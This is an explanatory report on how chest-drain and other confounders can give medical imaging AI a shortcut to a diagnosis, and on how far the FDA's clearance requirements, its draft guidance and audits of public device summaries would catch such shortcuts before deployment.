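# What cleared medical AI devices show about catching shortcut learning before deployment

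## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean for an imaging device to be cleared?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model meant to recognise a disease instead predicts it from another feature that happened to accompany the disease in the training data. In medical imaging, that feature may be a marker that one hospital puts on its films, the look of a particular scanner's images, or equipment attached to the patient. Such a model can do well on test images where the feature still accompanies the disease, and badly on patients in whom it does not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether diagnostic software may be sold in the United States, largely from tests that manufacturers submit, so a model that relies on a shortcut could go on sale if those tests do not reveal it.

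The standard example concerns pneumothorax, in which air in the pleural space (the gap between the lung and the chest wall) makes the lung collapse partly or completely (Rahman, 2025, *Pneumothorax*). Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube passed through the chest wall to let the air out, and the drain is clearly visible on the next X-ray. Because this treatment is so common, many collections of X-rays labelled for pneumothorax contain a large number of images that show drains (Seah, 2021).

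Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the consequence while reviewing one model's errors. The model was trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model missed had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained and scored the model on each group separately.

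They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain, and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall result mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

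Patients who already have a chest tube need an alert least, because a drained pneumothorax is usually under control, while an untreated one can kill. A use case that the American College of Radiology (ACR) published for this type of software puts a suspected pneumothorax without a chest tube ahead of one with a tube in the reading queue.

A gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is consistent with a shortcut but does not establish one, because doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces, which are also easier to see. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. They trained models on the same public set and on CheXpert, another large set of chest X-rays, and the models' scores were higher when a drain was present. This held even for CheXpert patients who had no pneumothorax, so the size of the collapse cannot explain it.

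The problem persists in newer models. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent. On images with only one of the two, its AUC fell to 0.23, far worse than guessing. A classifier built on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images, also gave inflated scores to patients with drains. The exact figures are rough because the CheXpert test set held only 100 images and most of the drain labels came from another model, but the gap is too wide for those limits to explain. When Kina and Petersen rescaled the standard network's scores separately for images with and without drains, the 0.23 rose to 0.73, so the network had evidently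 also learned real signs of pneumothorax that the drain's effect on the scores had masked.

### Shortcuts, confounders and changes of hospital

A shortcut is a feature the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A confounder is a variable linked to both the disease label and the look of the image, such as the scanner, the ward or a treatment already given. A confounder in the data becomes a shortcut only if a particular model comes to rely on it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) found that this reliance varied with how strongly the confounder was correlated with the diagnosis in training. In their chest X-ray experiment, the diagnosis was pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the confounder was the patient's sex.

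A site effect is a difference in a model's results between hospitals, whatever its cause. For example, a model might find 92% of pneumothoraces at one hospital and 80% at another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. Müller and Berens illustrate it with a correlation that reverses between the training and test images. That kind of shift exposes a shortcut, but many other shifts lower accuracy without a shortcut being involved.

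Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-ray but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. If its detection rates for subtle and other fractures stayed the same at a hospital where half the fractures were subtle, it would find about 94% of all fractures there, and the drop would be due only to the harder cases.

A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut. Olesen and colleagues list several possible reasons why a model does badly on a group of patients: too few such patients in training, noisier images or labels, an intrinsically harder task, and shortcut learning. Steady accuracy does not rule out a shortcut either, because a model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax can still do well at a new hospital that also treats the condition with drains.

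Telling the causes apart takes a test designed for the purpose. Olesen and colleagues ran one to investigate why pneumothorax models in earlier studies had performed differently on men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The models' AUC differed significantly between the sexes, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers evened out the share of drains. The drains seem to have caused much of a gap that could have been mistaken for a biological difference, though the patients' other illnesses may have contributed.

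### Measures of accuracy

The AUC measures how well a model ranks images, but a device in a hospital must either flag each image or not. Its manufacturer therefore fixes an operating point, the score above which the software flags an image. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, so flagging 90 out of 100 is a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, so leaving 850 out of 1,000 unflagged is a specificity of 85%. Lowering the operating point from 0.5 to 0.3 might raise sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 70%. The AUC would stay the same because the images' scores would not change.

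A new scanner can also make results worse without a shortcut. If it makes every score a little lower, the device may rank patients as well as before, but its sensitivity at the old operating point drops. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. In the example above, the device flags 90 sick people and 150 healthy ones, so 38% of its alerts are correct. If only 10 people in 1,010 have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity give 9 correct alerts and 150 false ones, so fewer than 6% are correct.

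The value of a test result also depends on where the images came from. Suppose a company collects 10,000 scans from three hospitals and trains a model on 9,000 of them. Testing the model on the remaining 1,000 is internal validation. Testing it on 500 scans from a fourth hospital, which supplied none of the training data, is external validation. If a university runs the fourth-hospital test without the company, the validation is also independent. The images in an internal test come from the same scanners and reflect the same treatment habits as the training data, so a shortcut will usually still work on them.

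### Clearance, De Novo and approval

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device and sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). AI devices have most often been in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). They reach the market by one of three routes.

Most take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technological differences must not, in the FDA's words as quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". The agency says it usually decides within 90 days. Comparison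 with a predicate cannot expose a fault that both products share, such as a learned shortcut, so any evidence of one has to come from the performance tests submitted with the application.

The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA creates a new device type and sets rules for it, and later devices of that type can then use the first as their predicate. A recent order of this kind, the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), took effect on 17 June 2026, although the classification had applied since February 2023. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains that other manufacturers of such software can now file a 510(k) instead of their own De Novo request.

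Premarket approval is the route for Class III devices, and it requires clinical evidence for the device itself. Only these devices are "approved" in the strict sense. When the FDA launched its public list of AI devices, it distinguished between 510(k) clearance, a granted De Novo request and an approved premarket application. In everyday usage, "approval" often covers all three, as it does in the title of *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025). That paper counted 950 AI devices authorised up to June 2024, of which 924 had 510(k) clearance, 22 had come through De Novo and 4 had premarket approval. It adds that the 510(k) route does not require independent clinical data on performance or safety. A cleared device is one that the FDA has judged equivalent to an earlier product, with or without evidence from a clinical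 study.

Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions, and the agency refused on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports an exchange that bears directly on shortcuts. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected a device's safety, since they look at the same images. The FDA answered that the patient's true state is often unknown until after a misdiagnosis. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a further Federal Register notice on exempting these devices, dated 16 September 2026.

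### What the clinician sees

Software that helps interpret medical images is called computer-aided detection or diagnosis (CAD). *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) sorts FDA-cleared CAD products into five types by what they show the clinician.

| Type | Abbreviation | What the clinician gets |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | CADt | A flag that moves the scan up the reading list, with no mark on the image |
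| Detection | CADe | Marks on suspected lesions |
| Diagnosis | CADx | A score or category, without a search for lesions across the scan |
| Detection and diagnosis | CADe/x | Marks on suspected lesions, plus a score for the lesion or the whole scan |
| Autonomous | CADa | A finished result, with no clinician reading the image |

Triage is the most common type, making up 59% of the 104 products that McNamara and colleagues found among clearances from January 2016 to October 2023. Detection was next at 19%. One current triage product, a2z-Omni-Triage, looks for nine findings on abdominal and pelvic CT scans, including pneumothorax (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). DeepHealth's Chest XRay, a detection product, uses a foundation model to locate suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Clears Chest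 X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*). The first autonomous system was LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

The types differ in how easily a radiologist could notice a shortcut. If a detection device marked the drain instead of the edge of the lung, the mark would look odd. A triage flag doesn't show whether the drain or the lung edge triggered it, so the radiologist wouldn't have that clue.

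Carey reports that the FDA, in its reply to Harrison.ai, insisted that a device that searches for lesions requires different evaluation methods from one that scores a finding the user has already picked out.

### The FDA's list

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, counted 1,614 entries in the version of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to 29 June. The FDA log records the September update but gives no total. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, downloaded the list in March 2026 and found 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, close to IntuitionLabs' 1,433 for the same period. The FDA sometimes adds older devices to the list, as MedTech Dive notes, which would explain the small difference.

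Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of authorised AI devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that it made up 76% of the devices authorised through 2025. It also accounted for 135 of the 181 decisions from the first half of 2026. According to Lee and Youn, radiology's share of new authorisations peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

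These totals overstate the number of products that could have learned a shortcut to a disease. Each entry is an authorisation, so an updated version of a product counts again. The 104 products in McNamara and colleagues' database had a total of 140 clearances. Also, many radiology entries are for software that manages and processes images but makes no diagnosis. The 140 clearances in the database are equal to about a fifth of the 691 devices on the FDA's list in October 2023.

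The list also omits some AI devices. On the page that carries it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA cautions that the list is "not a comprehensive resource". Staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and by device classification, so they can miss a product whose summary lacks those terms. Each entry links to the FDA's record for the device, which may include a public summary of the evidence. The agency says these summaries leave out most of the information that an application may contain.

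## What evidence does the FDA ask for before clearance?

Manufacturers of radiology software have to meet special controls, which are binding requirements that the FDA attaches to a particular type of Class II device. The FDA also publishes guidance documents with advice on how to meet these requirements, but a manufacturer can depart from the advice if it satisfies the law in another way.

The special controls require results for subgroups defined by confounders, but they do not mention shortcuts. FDA guidance that was still a draft in mid-2026 describes how a model learns a shortcut.

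### The special controls

Each device type has its own section in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 892.2060, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, covers diagnosis software and is available on eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, has the sections on the other types.

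| Section | Device type | Test of the software alone | Other evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Diagnosis (CADx), for possible cancers | Required | Clinicians must perform better with the device |
| 892.2070 | Detection (CADe) | Required, in a form that suits the device | Clinicians must perform better with the device |
| 892.2080 | Triage (CADt) | Required | The device must speed up review of urgent scans or otherwise triage effectively |
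| 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Required, including the accuracy of any marks | Clinicians must detect or diagnose better with the device |

Manufacturers usually show that clinicians perform better with the software by running a reader study, in which clinicians interpret scans with and without it. For combined detection and diagnosis products, the readers must match the intended users in training, certification and experience. Triage software needs no reader study because the only result it gives the clinician is an alert.

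A reader study is a poor way to find a shortcut. If the software misses a collapsed lung that has no drain, a radiologist in the study may well see it anyway, and the readers' average can still improve because the software helped on other scans. The standalone test shows the model's own performance more clearly, if the manufacturer breaks down the results in the right way.

All four sections have nearly the same requirement on subgroups. The test set must contain enough cases from "important cohorts" for the manufacturer to estimate the device's performance in each one, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data). Examples of these cohorts include groups defined by "clinically relevant confounders", by the patient's other diseases, and by how the image was acquired. The labelling must summarise the results by relevant confounders, such as lesion and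 organ characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment in the case of triage software.

These provisions would cover a shortcut based on the scanner if the manufacturer reported sensitivity and specificity for each scanner model. They could also cover chest drains, which are relevant to pneumothorax. But the rules' examples do not include treatment already given, the hospital, or objects in the image, so whether these are checked depends largely on whether the manufacturer and the FDA reviewer think of them. The rules also set no minimum performance for any subgroup.

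Small subgroups are another difficulty. Suppose a manufacturer tests a pneumothorax triage device on 200 X-rays that show the disease, 160 with a drain and 40 without. It wants the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80%. The device flags 152 of the 160 X-rays with drains and 28 of the 40 without. Overall sensitivity is 90%, with an interval of about 85% to 93%, so the device meets the goal.

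In this example, sensitivity is 95% in patients with a drain and 70% in those without. The confidence interval for the 40 patients without drains runs from about 55% to 82%, so the result would not prove that the device's sensitivity falls below 80% in that group. If the manufacturer never sorted the cases by drain, nobody would see the gap.

In June, the FDA (2026) issued an order creating section 892.2055, which covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from images under a pre-agreed plan for updates. Manufacturers must describe the training data in detail, including clinically relevant confounders, and must test the software on data independent of the data used in development. The sections on triage, detection and diagnosis software contain neither requirement, although the FDA asks for both in its draft guidance.

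None of the four sections requires a manufacturer to collect data after release. When the FDA (2020) put detection software into Class II, a commenter recommended a special control requiring such data where necessary, to compare the device's performance in clinical use with its results before release. The rule on detection software does not include one.

The special controls also require the subgroup results to appear in the labelling, which is separate from the public summary on the FDA's website. A manufacturer may therefore have done a subgroup analysis even if the public summary doesn't include the results.

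### The FDA's advice on shortcuts

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025. It covers 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval applications. In FDA guidance, the word "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

The draft treats shortcuts as a form of bias. The FDA warns that during training a model can learn to recognise features that are unique to particular scanners, groups of patients or hospitals and have little to do with anatomy or disease. In one of its two examples of confounding in image recognition, the same instrument produced all the images of diseased patients. In the other, those images include a ruler, as photographs of melanoma sometimes do. A model that learns from such features can make predictions that are "seemingly accurate (but misleading)".

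The FDA says data from other countries can have a similar effect if patients, medical practice or standards of care differ from those in the United States. It adds that a model can pick up spurious features even from representative training data, and that the risk grows when different groups of patients come from different hospitals. For example, if most of the sick patients in a training set belong to one demographic group, the model may treat membership in that group as a sign of disease.

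The FDA warns that when the development and validation data share confounders, it may be particularly difficult to identify the false correlations behind apparently correct predictions. For example, if every melanoma photograph in both sets has a ruler and no other photograph does, a model that detects rulers will get a perfect score.

As its main remedy, the FDA recommends that test images generally come from hospitals that supplied none of the development data, and that developers have no access to those images. It also suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Testing at other hospitals would expose a model that relies on a marker only one hospital uses, but not necessarily one that relies on chest drains.

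### What the draft asks manufacturers to submit

In the section on data management, the FDA asks manufacturers to name the hospitals that supplied images, give the dates of collection, and describe the data's limitations. Manufacturers should explain how they divided the development data and kept the test data separate. They should also show how patients, disease severity, scanners and imaging protocols are distributed in the data, analyse results by those characteristics, and explain any differences between the training and test data.

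Manufacturers should also explain their reference standard, the best available evidence of whether each patient has the disease. If clinicians supplied it, the application should state how many took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, how much they disagreed and how the manufacturer settled the disagreements. A reference standard can hide a shortcut if it contains the same error as the model. If the clinicians who label X-rays often assume a pneumothorax when they see a chest drain, a model that does the same will appear correct.

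The FDA recommends that manufacturers write a subgroup plan before validation testing begins. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, imaging equipment and "other relevant confounding factors", which could include a ruler or a drain. Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for a reasonable number of patients in it, even if that is too few for a statistically conclusive result. The 40 patients without drains in the example above might well be enough.

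In Appendix C, the FDA advises manufacturers to fix the protocol and statistical analysis before the test, and not to adjust the model after seeing the results. The people who establish the true diagnosis should not see the software's output. Manufacturers can judge success by comparing the end of a confidence interval with a performance goal set beforehand, as in the pneumothorax example. The agency generally does not accept a main analysis based on the estimate alone.

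The appendix also covers software that rejects poor-quality images before analysing them. If a device rejects 10 of 100 images and gets 81 of the other 90 right, its accuracy on the images it analysed is 90%. But the rejected images may have been difficult cases, not just poor-quality ones. The FDA suggests a worst-case calculation that counts all the rejected images as errors, which would lower the accuracy to 81%. If the manufacturer broke the rejections down by scanner, the same check could show whether the device was rejecting many images from one type.

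According to the appendix, a study of a model's precision may consider small image changes that some models are sensitive to, such as rotation, brightness or random noise. Such tests would reveal a model that depends on fine image texture, but they would do little to reveal one that depends on a drain, because the drain is still visible when the image is rotated or slightly brighter.

The draft would give reviewers much of the information they need to suspect a shortcut, such as whether most of the positive images came from one hospital and most of the negative ones from another. The draft's practical effect is harder to judge, because reviewers could already ask for this information and manufacturers can use other approaches, since the guidance would not be binding even in final form. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, the agency's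 second tier of planned guidance.

### The Harrison.ai petition

While the draft was pending, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to end premarket review of the four types of software in the table above. The company filed the petition on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

The FDA set out the terms in its notice *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). A manufacturer that already held a 510(k) clearance could release further products without submitting a new 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for a triage device, but for the other three types, a clearance for any of the three was enough. A company with a cleared detector of lung nodules could therefore have released software to diagnose breast cancer without FDA review.

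In exchange, the manufacturer would have had to monitor its products after release and meet new requirements on transparency and training. The American College of Radiology (2026) explained in its comments that hospitals would also have had to be able to export the AI results, and that manufacturers could have supplied only sites with a training programme for the device. The existing special controls would have remained in force, so manufacturers would still have had to test their software on subgroups, but the FDA would not have checked those tests before the product went on sale.

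The offer of monitoring had some value because the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application. Monitoring can also cover patients and scanners that were missing from the original test. But it reveals a shortcut only if someone establishes the true diagnosis and compares the right groups of patients, and by then the device is already in use.

Harrison.ai argued mainly that the review process kept useful products from American patients. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that, in its petition, the company said manufacturers often cut their products down to a few narrowly defined tasks for the US market. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the decision, the company cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. It said that AI assisted with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology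 tasks in the United States, and that software that checks for more than 100 findings could help where X-rays taken at night wait hours for a radiologist.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which represents more than 52,000 radiologists and other imaging professionals, opposed the petition. RSNA (2026) argued that success with one product is weak evidence about the next, because each has its own training data, patients and type of image. For example, a mammogram model that works gives no assurance that a lung nodule model will. The society also warned that AI failures can go unnoticed, because a missed finding or a badly ordered reading list does not look like a malfunction. It added that many radiology practices report that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients.

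The American College of Radiology was less direct and listed changes the FDA should make if it granted the petition. Its members doubted that one clearance proved a company's competence across different diseases and types of scan. The college also pointed out that hospitals receive no dedicated payment for checking AI devices, and that small practices may lack the resources to do so. Exempt products would have no public 510(k) summary, so outsiders would lose their main source of information about testing. The college asked for a public replacement for the summary and for mandatory participation in an independent national registry, with results broken down by patient and technical subgroups.

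It also had doubts about existing reporting. The FDA's database of device problems relies on complaints, and a radiologist who disagrees with an AI result usually writes the correct finding in the report without filing a complaint. A shortcut that causes occasional errors across many hospitals could easily go unreported.

The law gave the FDA 180 days to answer the petition, after which it would have counted as granted. The agency denied it on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency said exempting these devices would not be in the public interest and that it had no legal power to do so. According to Carey, the agency objected that a company may hold a clearance without any experience of the methods used to develop the cleared device. It also found that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each manufacturer's monitoring plan.

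The FDA used screening mammography as an example of why users cannot be relied on to notice errors. When software marks a suspected cancer, a doctor often cannot tell whether the mark is correct without a biopsy. This is a strong reason not to rely on radiologists to find shortcuts, especially since a shortcut may produce correct answers most of the time.

### What the holds reveal

The FDA also wrote in its letter, as Carey reports, that it had put a hold on every 510(k) it went on to clear over several years under one product code, the label for a narrow category of device. In each case, the reasons included deficiencies in the performance testing methods or results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised CAD product.

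The review of CuraRad-ICH, a triage product, may have had such an interruption. Its file number, K192167, dates from 2019, but the FDA's clearance letter of 13 April 2020 lists 24 March 2020 as the date of receipt (FDA, 2020). A gap like that usually means the company sent more material after its first filing, though that material may not have been about testing.

Harrison.ai drew a different lesson from the holds, arguing in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that a rate of 100% shows a problem with the FDA's expectations and not with the manufacturers. The company described the figure as covering all submissions filed and as involving test deficiencies "in most cases", whereas Carey's account limits it to devices that were eventually cleared.

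Both readings are possible. If even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA may be explaining its requirements badly. But the figure also shows that reviewers question the evidence a manufacturer first sends. It does not show that they find shortcuts, because a deficiency in testing could be a missing scanner subgroup, but it could equally be too few patients or an unclear reference standard.

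Harrison.ai also supported proposals from the public comments that would change the evidence itself. One was to accept standalone tests as the main evidence in place of reader studies, which are expensive because many clinicians must read many scans. The American College of Radiology had also suggested that the FDA could consider this for exempt devices used by qualified specialists. The change could make it easier to find shortcuts if manufacturers spent the savings on more images and better subgroups. Another proposal was to accept more data from outside the United States, which would add variety but also the kind of confounding the FDA describes in its draft guidance.

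### Tests for a named shortcut

No special control requires a manufacturer to name a feature its model might use as a shortcut and test whether the model relies on it. For pneumothorax, such a test would need X-rays of patients with and without the disease, including some with a chest drain and some without in each group. A model that relies on drains would miss more pneumothoraces in patients without drains and raise more false alarms in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. The necessary images exist, since the CheXpert collection includes patients in this last group.

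A reviewer could ask for this test under the existing rules by treating the drain as a clinically relevant confounder. The draft guidance would support the request, since the FDA asks there for subgroup results for relevant confounding factors. In both cases, someone must first suspect that the drain is a confounder. A manufacturer that has not noticed how often drains accompany pneumothorax in its training data has no reason to include them in its subgroup plan, and a reviewer may not know to ask.

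## What do the public clearance records show was tested?

Outsiders can rarely find out whether a manufacturer or reviewer thought to check for drains, because the FDA publishes only a summary of each application. Since 2021, several research teams have read hundreds of these summaries and counted how many give the number of test hospitals, describe the patients or break down the results by subgroup.

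In every audit, most summaries lacked most of these details. Some of the auditors conclude that manufacturers don't test their products enough. Two researchers who have developed cleared devices reply that a summary is poor evidence of what a manufacturer tested.

### The audits

In 2021, Wu and colleagues published the first of these audits, which covered 130 devices, together with an experiment on pneumothorax models. According to *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, 28% of the summaries gave details of an evaluation at more than one site, and only 3% of the devices had prospective data. Prospective data come from patients whom researchers enrol after planning the test, while retrospective data come from scans already in an archive.

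Larger audits followed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 devices and records the study design, sites, sample size and any results by subgroup. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices in much the same way and records whether each had a clinical performance study. Sivakumar and colleagues examined the testing of the 717 radiology devices for which they could find documents.

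*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,105 summaries for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. Two of these, fairness and universality, bear on shortcuts. Fairness covers subgroup results, and universality covers tests across several hospitals, scanners or outside datasets. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for registered trials and publications connected with each device.

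| Audit | Devices and period | Sites | Prospective data | Clinical testing | Demographics | Subgroup results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130, to 2020 | 28% (more than one site) | 3% | – | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, 1995 to July 2023 | 18.4% (site locations) | 7.7% | – | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | – | 10.5% of 505 | 55.9% | – | Sex 28.7%, age 23.2%, both of 505 |
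| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, 1995 to June 2024 | – | 5% | 29% | – | – |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105, 2021 to 2025 | 33.5% of 519 (several sites, scanners or datasets) | – | – | – | 25.0% of 519 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | – | 2.5% (registered trials) | 0.2% (patient outcomes) | – | 9 of 34 trials |

A dash marks an item with no comparable figure. The prospective figures for Lin's and Windecker's teams count every device with at least some prospective data, 53 in each audit.

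### Why the percentages disagree

The published figures differ partly because they use different denominators. Lin and colleagues found a figure for sensitivity in 24.0% of summaries. Windecker and colleagues found one in 36.2%, but they counted only the 505 devices with a clinical performance study. Across all 903 devices, the share is 20.3%, slightly lower than Lin's. The share with information on sex subgroups likewise falls from 28.7% to 16.1%, and the share for age subgroups falls from 23.2% to 13.0%.

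Salih and colleagues removed 586 of their 1,105 reports before calculating any percentages, because those reports contained no evidence on their criteria. Including them lowers the share with evidence on fairness from 25.0% to 11.8%, and on universality from 33.5% to 15.7%. The search may also have missed some evidence, because it began with keywords such as "fairness", "bias" and "robustness", and did not include "subgroup", "scanner" or "site". A manufacturer could report sensitivity for each make of scanner without using any of the keywords. The team did check reports without keywords by hand, which should have caught some of these cases.

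The teams also used the same terms differently. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study for 55.9% of devices, while Sivakumar and colleagues found clinical testing for 29%. The mix of specialties cannot explain the gap. Windecker's 903 devices included 211 from outside radiology, and even if all of those had a clinical study, at least 294 radiology devices must have had one too. Sivakumar's team counted 208. They evidently defined clinical testing more narrowly, or at least differently, since only 15 of the 33 devices they recorded as prospectively tested also counted as clinically tested.

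Reviews also differ in what they count as "demographics". Lin's team found demographic characteristics for 4.5% of devices and sorted those devices by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities. Another review, of 692 devices, found the racial or ethnic make-up of the validation data in 3.6% of cases and the patients' ages in 18.4%, according to figures cited by Salih and colleagues. An audit that counts any mention of age will therefore report several times as much disclosure as one that looks for race.

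Lin and colleagues required separate performance results for subgroups. Windecker and colleagues recorded whether a summary gave information on sex and age subgroups, so they could have counted a summary that gave the number of women in the test but not the device's accuracy in women. This may be why their figure for sex is 16.1% of all devices, compared with 7.1% in Lin's audit.

The largest differences come from which documents each team used. Abulibdeh's team found registered trials for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices. Sivakumar's team read summaries for a smaller, mostly earlier set of devices and found prospective testing for 33. The publication counts differ even more. Lin's team searched two literature databases by product and manufacturer and found peer-reviewed research connected with 272 of 691 devices. Abulibdeh's team counted 12 publications for 1,357 devices, but included only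 papers from the 34 registered trials it had found through links on the FDA's pages. Its total leaves out any study without such a link.

Many of the devices in these audits don't diagnose anything. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list, about a quarter, were imaging systems with AI built in, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, counted 298 radiology products cleared up to October 2023, of which 200 were software for managing and processing images and 98 were for triage, detection or diagnosis.

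Sivakumar and colleagues found that manufacturers had tested only 56 radiology devices, or 8%, with a human operator. That low share doesn't show that manufacturers skipped required reader studies. The FDA's special controls call for evidence of improved clinician performance only for detection and diagnosis software, and Youssef's team found just 31 such products. The 56 devices could include a reader study for nearly all 31 products, but nobody has matched the two lists.

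### Sites, scanners and subgroups

Most of what the auditors counted has little to do with shortcuts. A larger sample, for example, gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity, but the estimate will still be misleading if all the patients with pneumothorax have chest drains. The more relevant details are where the images came from, which machines produced them, how the manufacturer established the diagnosis, and whether it broke down the results by subgroup.

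Among the 127 devices for which Lin and colleagues could find site locations, the median number of sites was four, and the middle half of devices had between two and seven. A typical device in this group therefore meets the draft guidance's suggestion of at least three sites, although the sites were not necessarily in the United States. Readers cannot tell from the number of sites whether the same hospitals also supplied training images, or whether each hospital supplied both sick and healthy patients. If two trauma centres provided all the brain haemorrhages and two outpatient clinics provided all the normal scans, a model could score well across four sites by recognising the clinics' scanners.

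In *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, Allegretto reports that an audit by Mihir Khunte and colleagues found that few cleared imaging products came with details of the patients or scanners in their studies. Health Imaging's *Experts question validation transparency of FDA approved AI devices* gives the number of AI imaging devices as 151 at the time, in November 2021.

The published literature gives a somewhat better picture. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* cites an analysis of the radiology AI market in which only 30% of individual studies used data from several centres and 25% used data from several scanners. But most products had evidence from both several centres and several scanners when all their studies were combined. Pathology products did worse, with about two-thirds of the studies that gave details of the slide scanner using only one platform.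 About half of the pathology products with publications had none until after approval, so some of this evidence could not have helped a regulator.

Most of the subgroups in the summaries are the wrong ones for finding a shortcut. Lin's team found subgroup results for 60 devices, including 49 with results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, five by body mass index, and one each by diabetes and skin tone. These are all patient traits, and the list doesn't include scanner, hospital or earlier treatment. Windecker's counts for sex and age also wouldn't capture a summary's result for sensitivity to pneumothoraces without drains.

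Results by sex can still give a first hint of a shortcut. Olesen and colleagues showed that drains seem to have caused much of the difference in performance between men and women in the CheXpert data. A manufacturer that saw such a difference might look for the cause. But if men and women had drains equally often, a comparison by sex would not reveal the same shortcut.

Robustness evidence was the most common kind in Salih's audit, appearing in 57.6% of the 519 reports, or 27% of all 1,105. It mainly concerned repeatability, meaning whether the software gives the same answer when it analyses the same or a similar scan again. A model that relies on drains will pass such a test easily. Some robustness evidence covered differences in how hospitals acquire images, which is more useful, but the published percentage combines both kinds.

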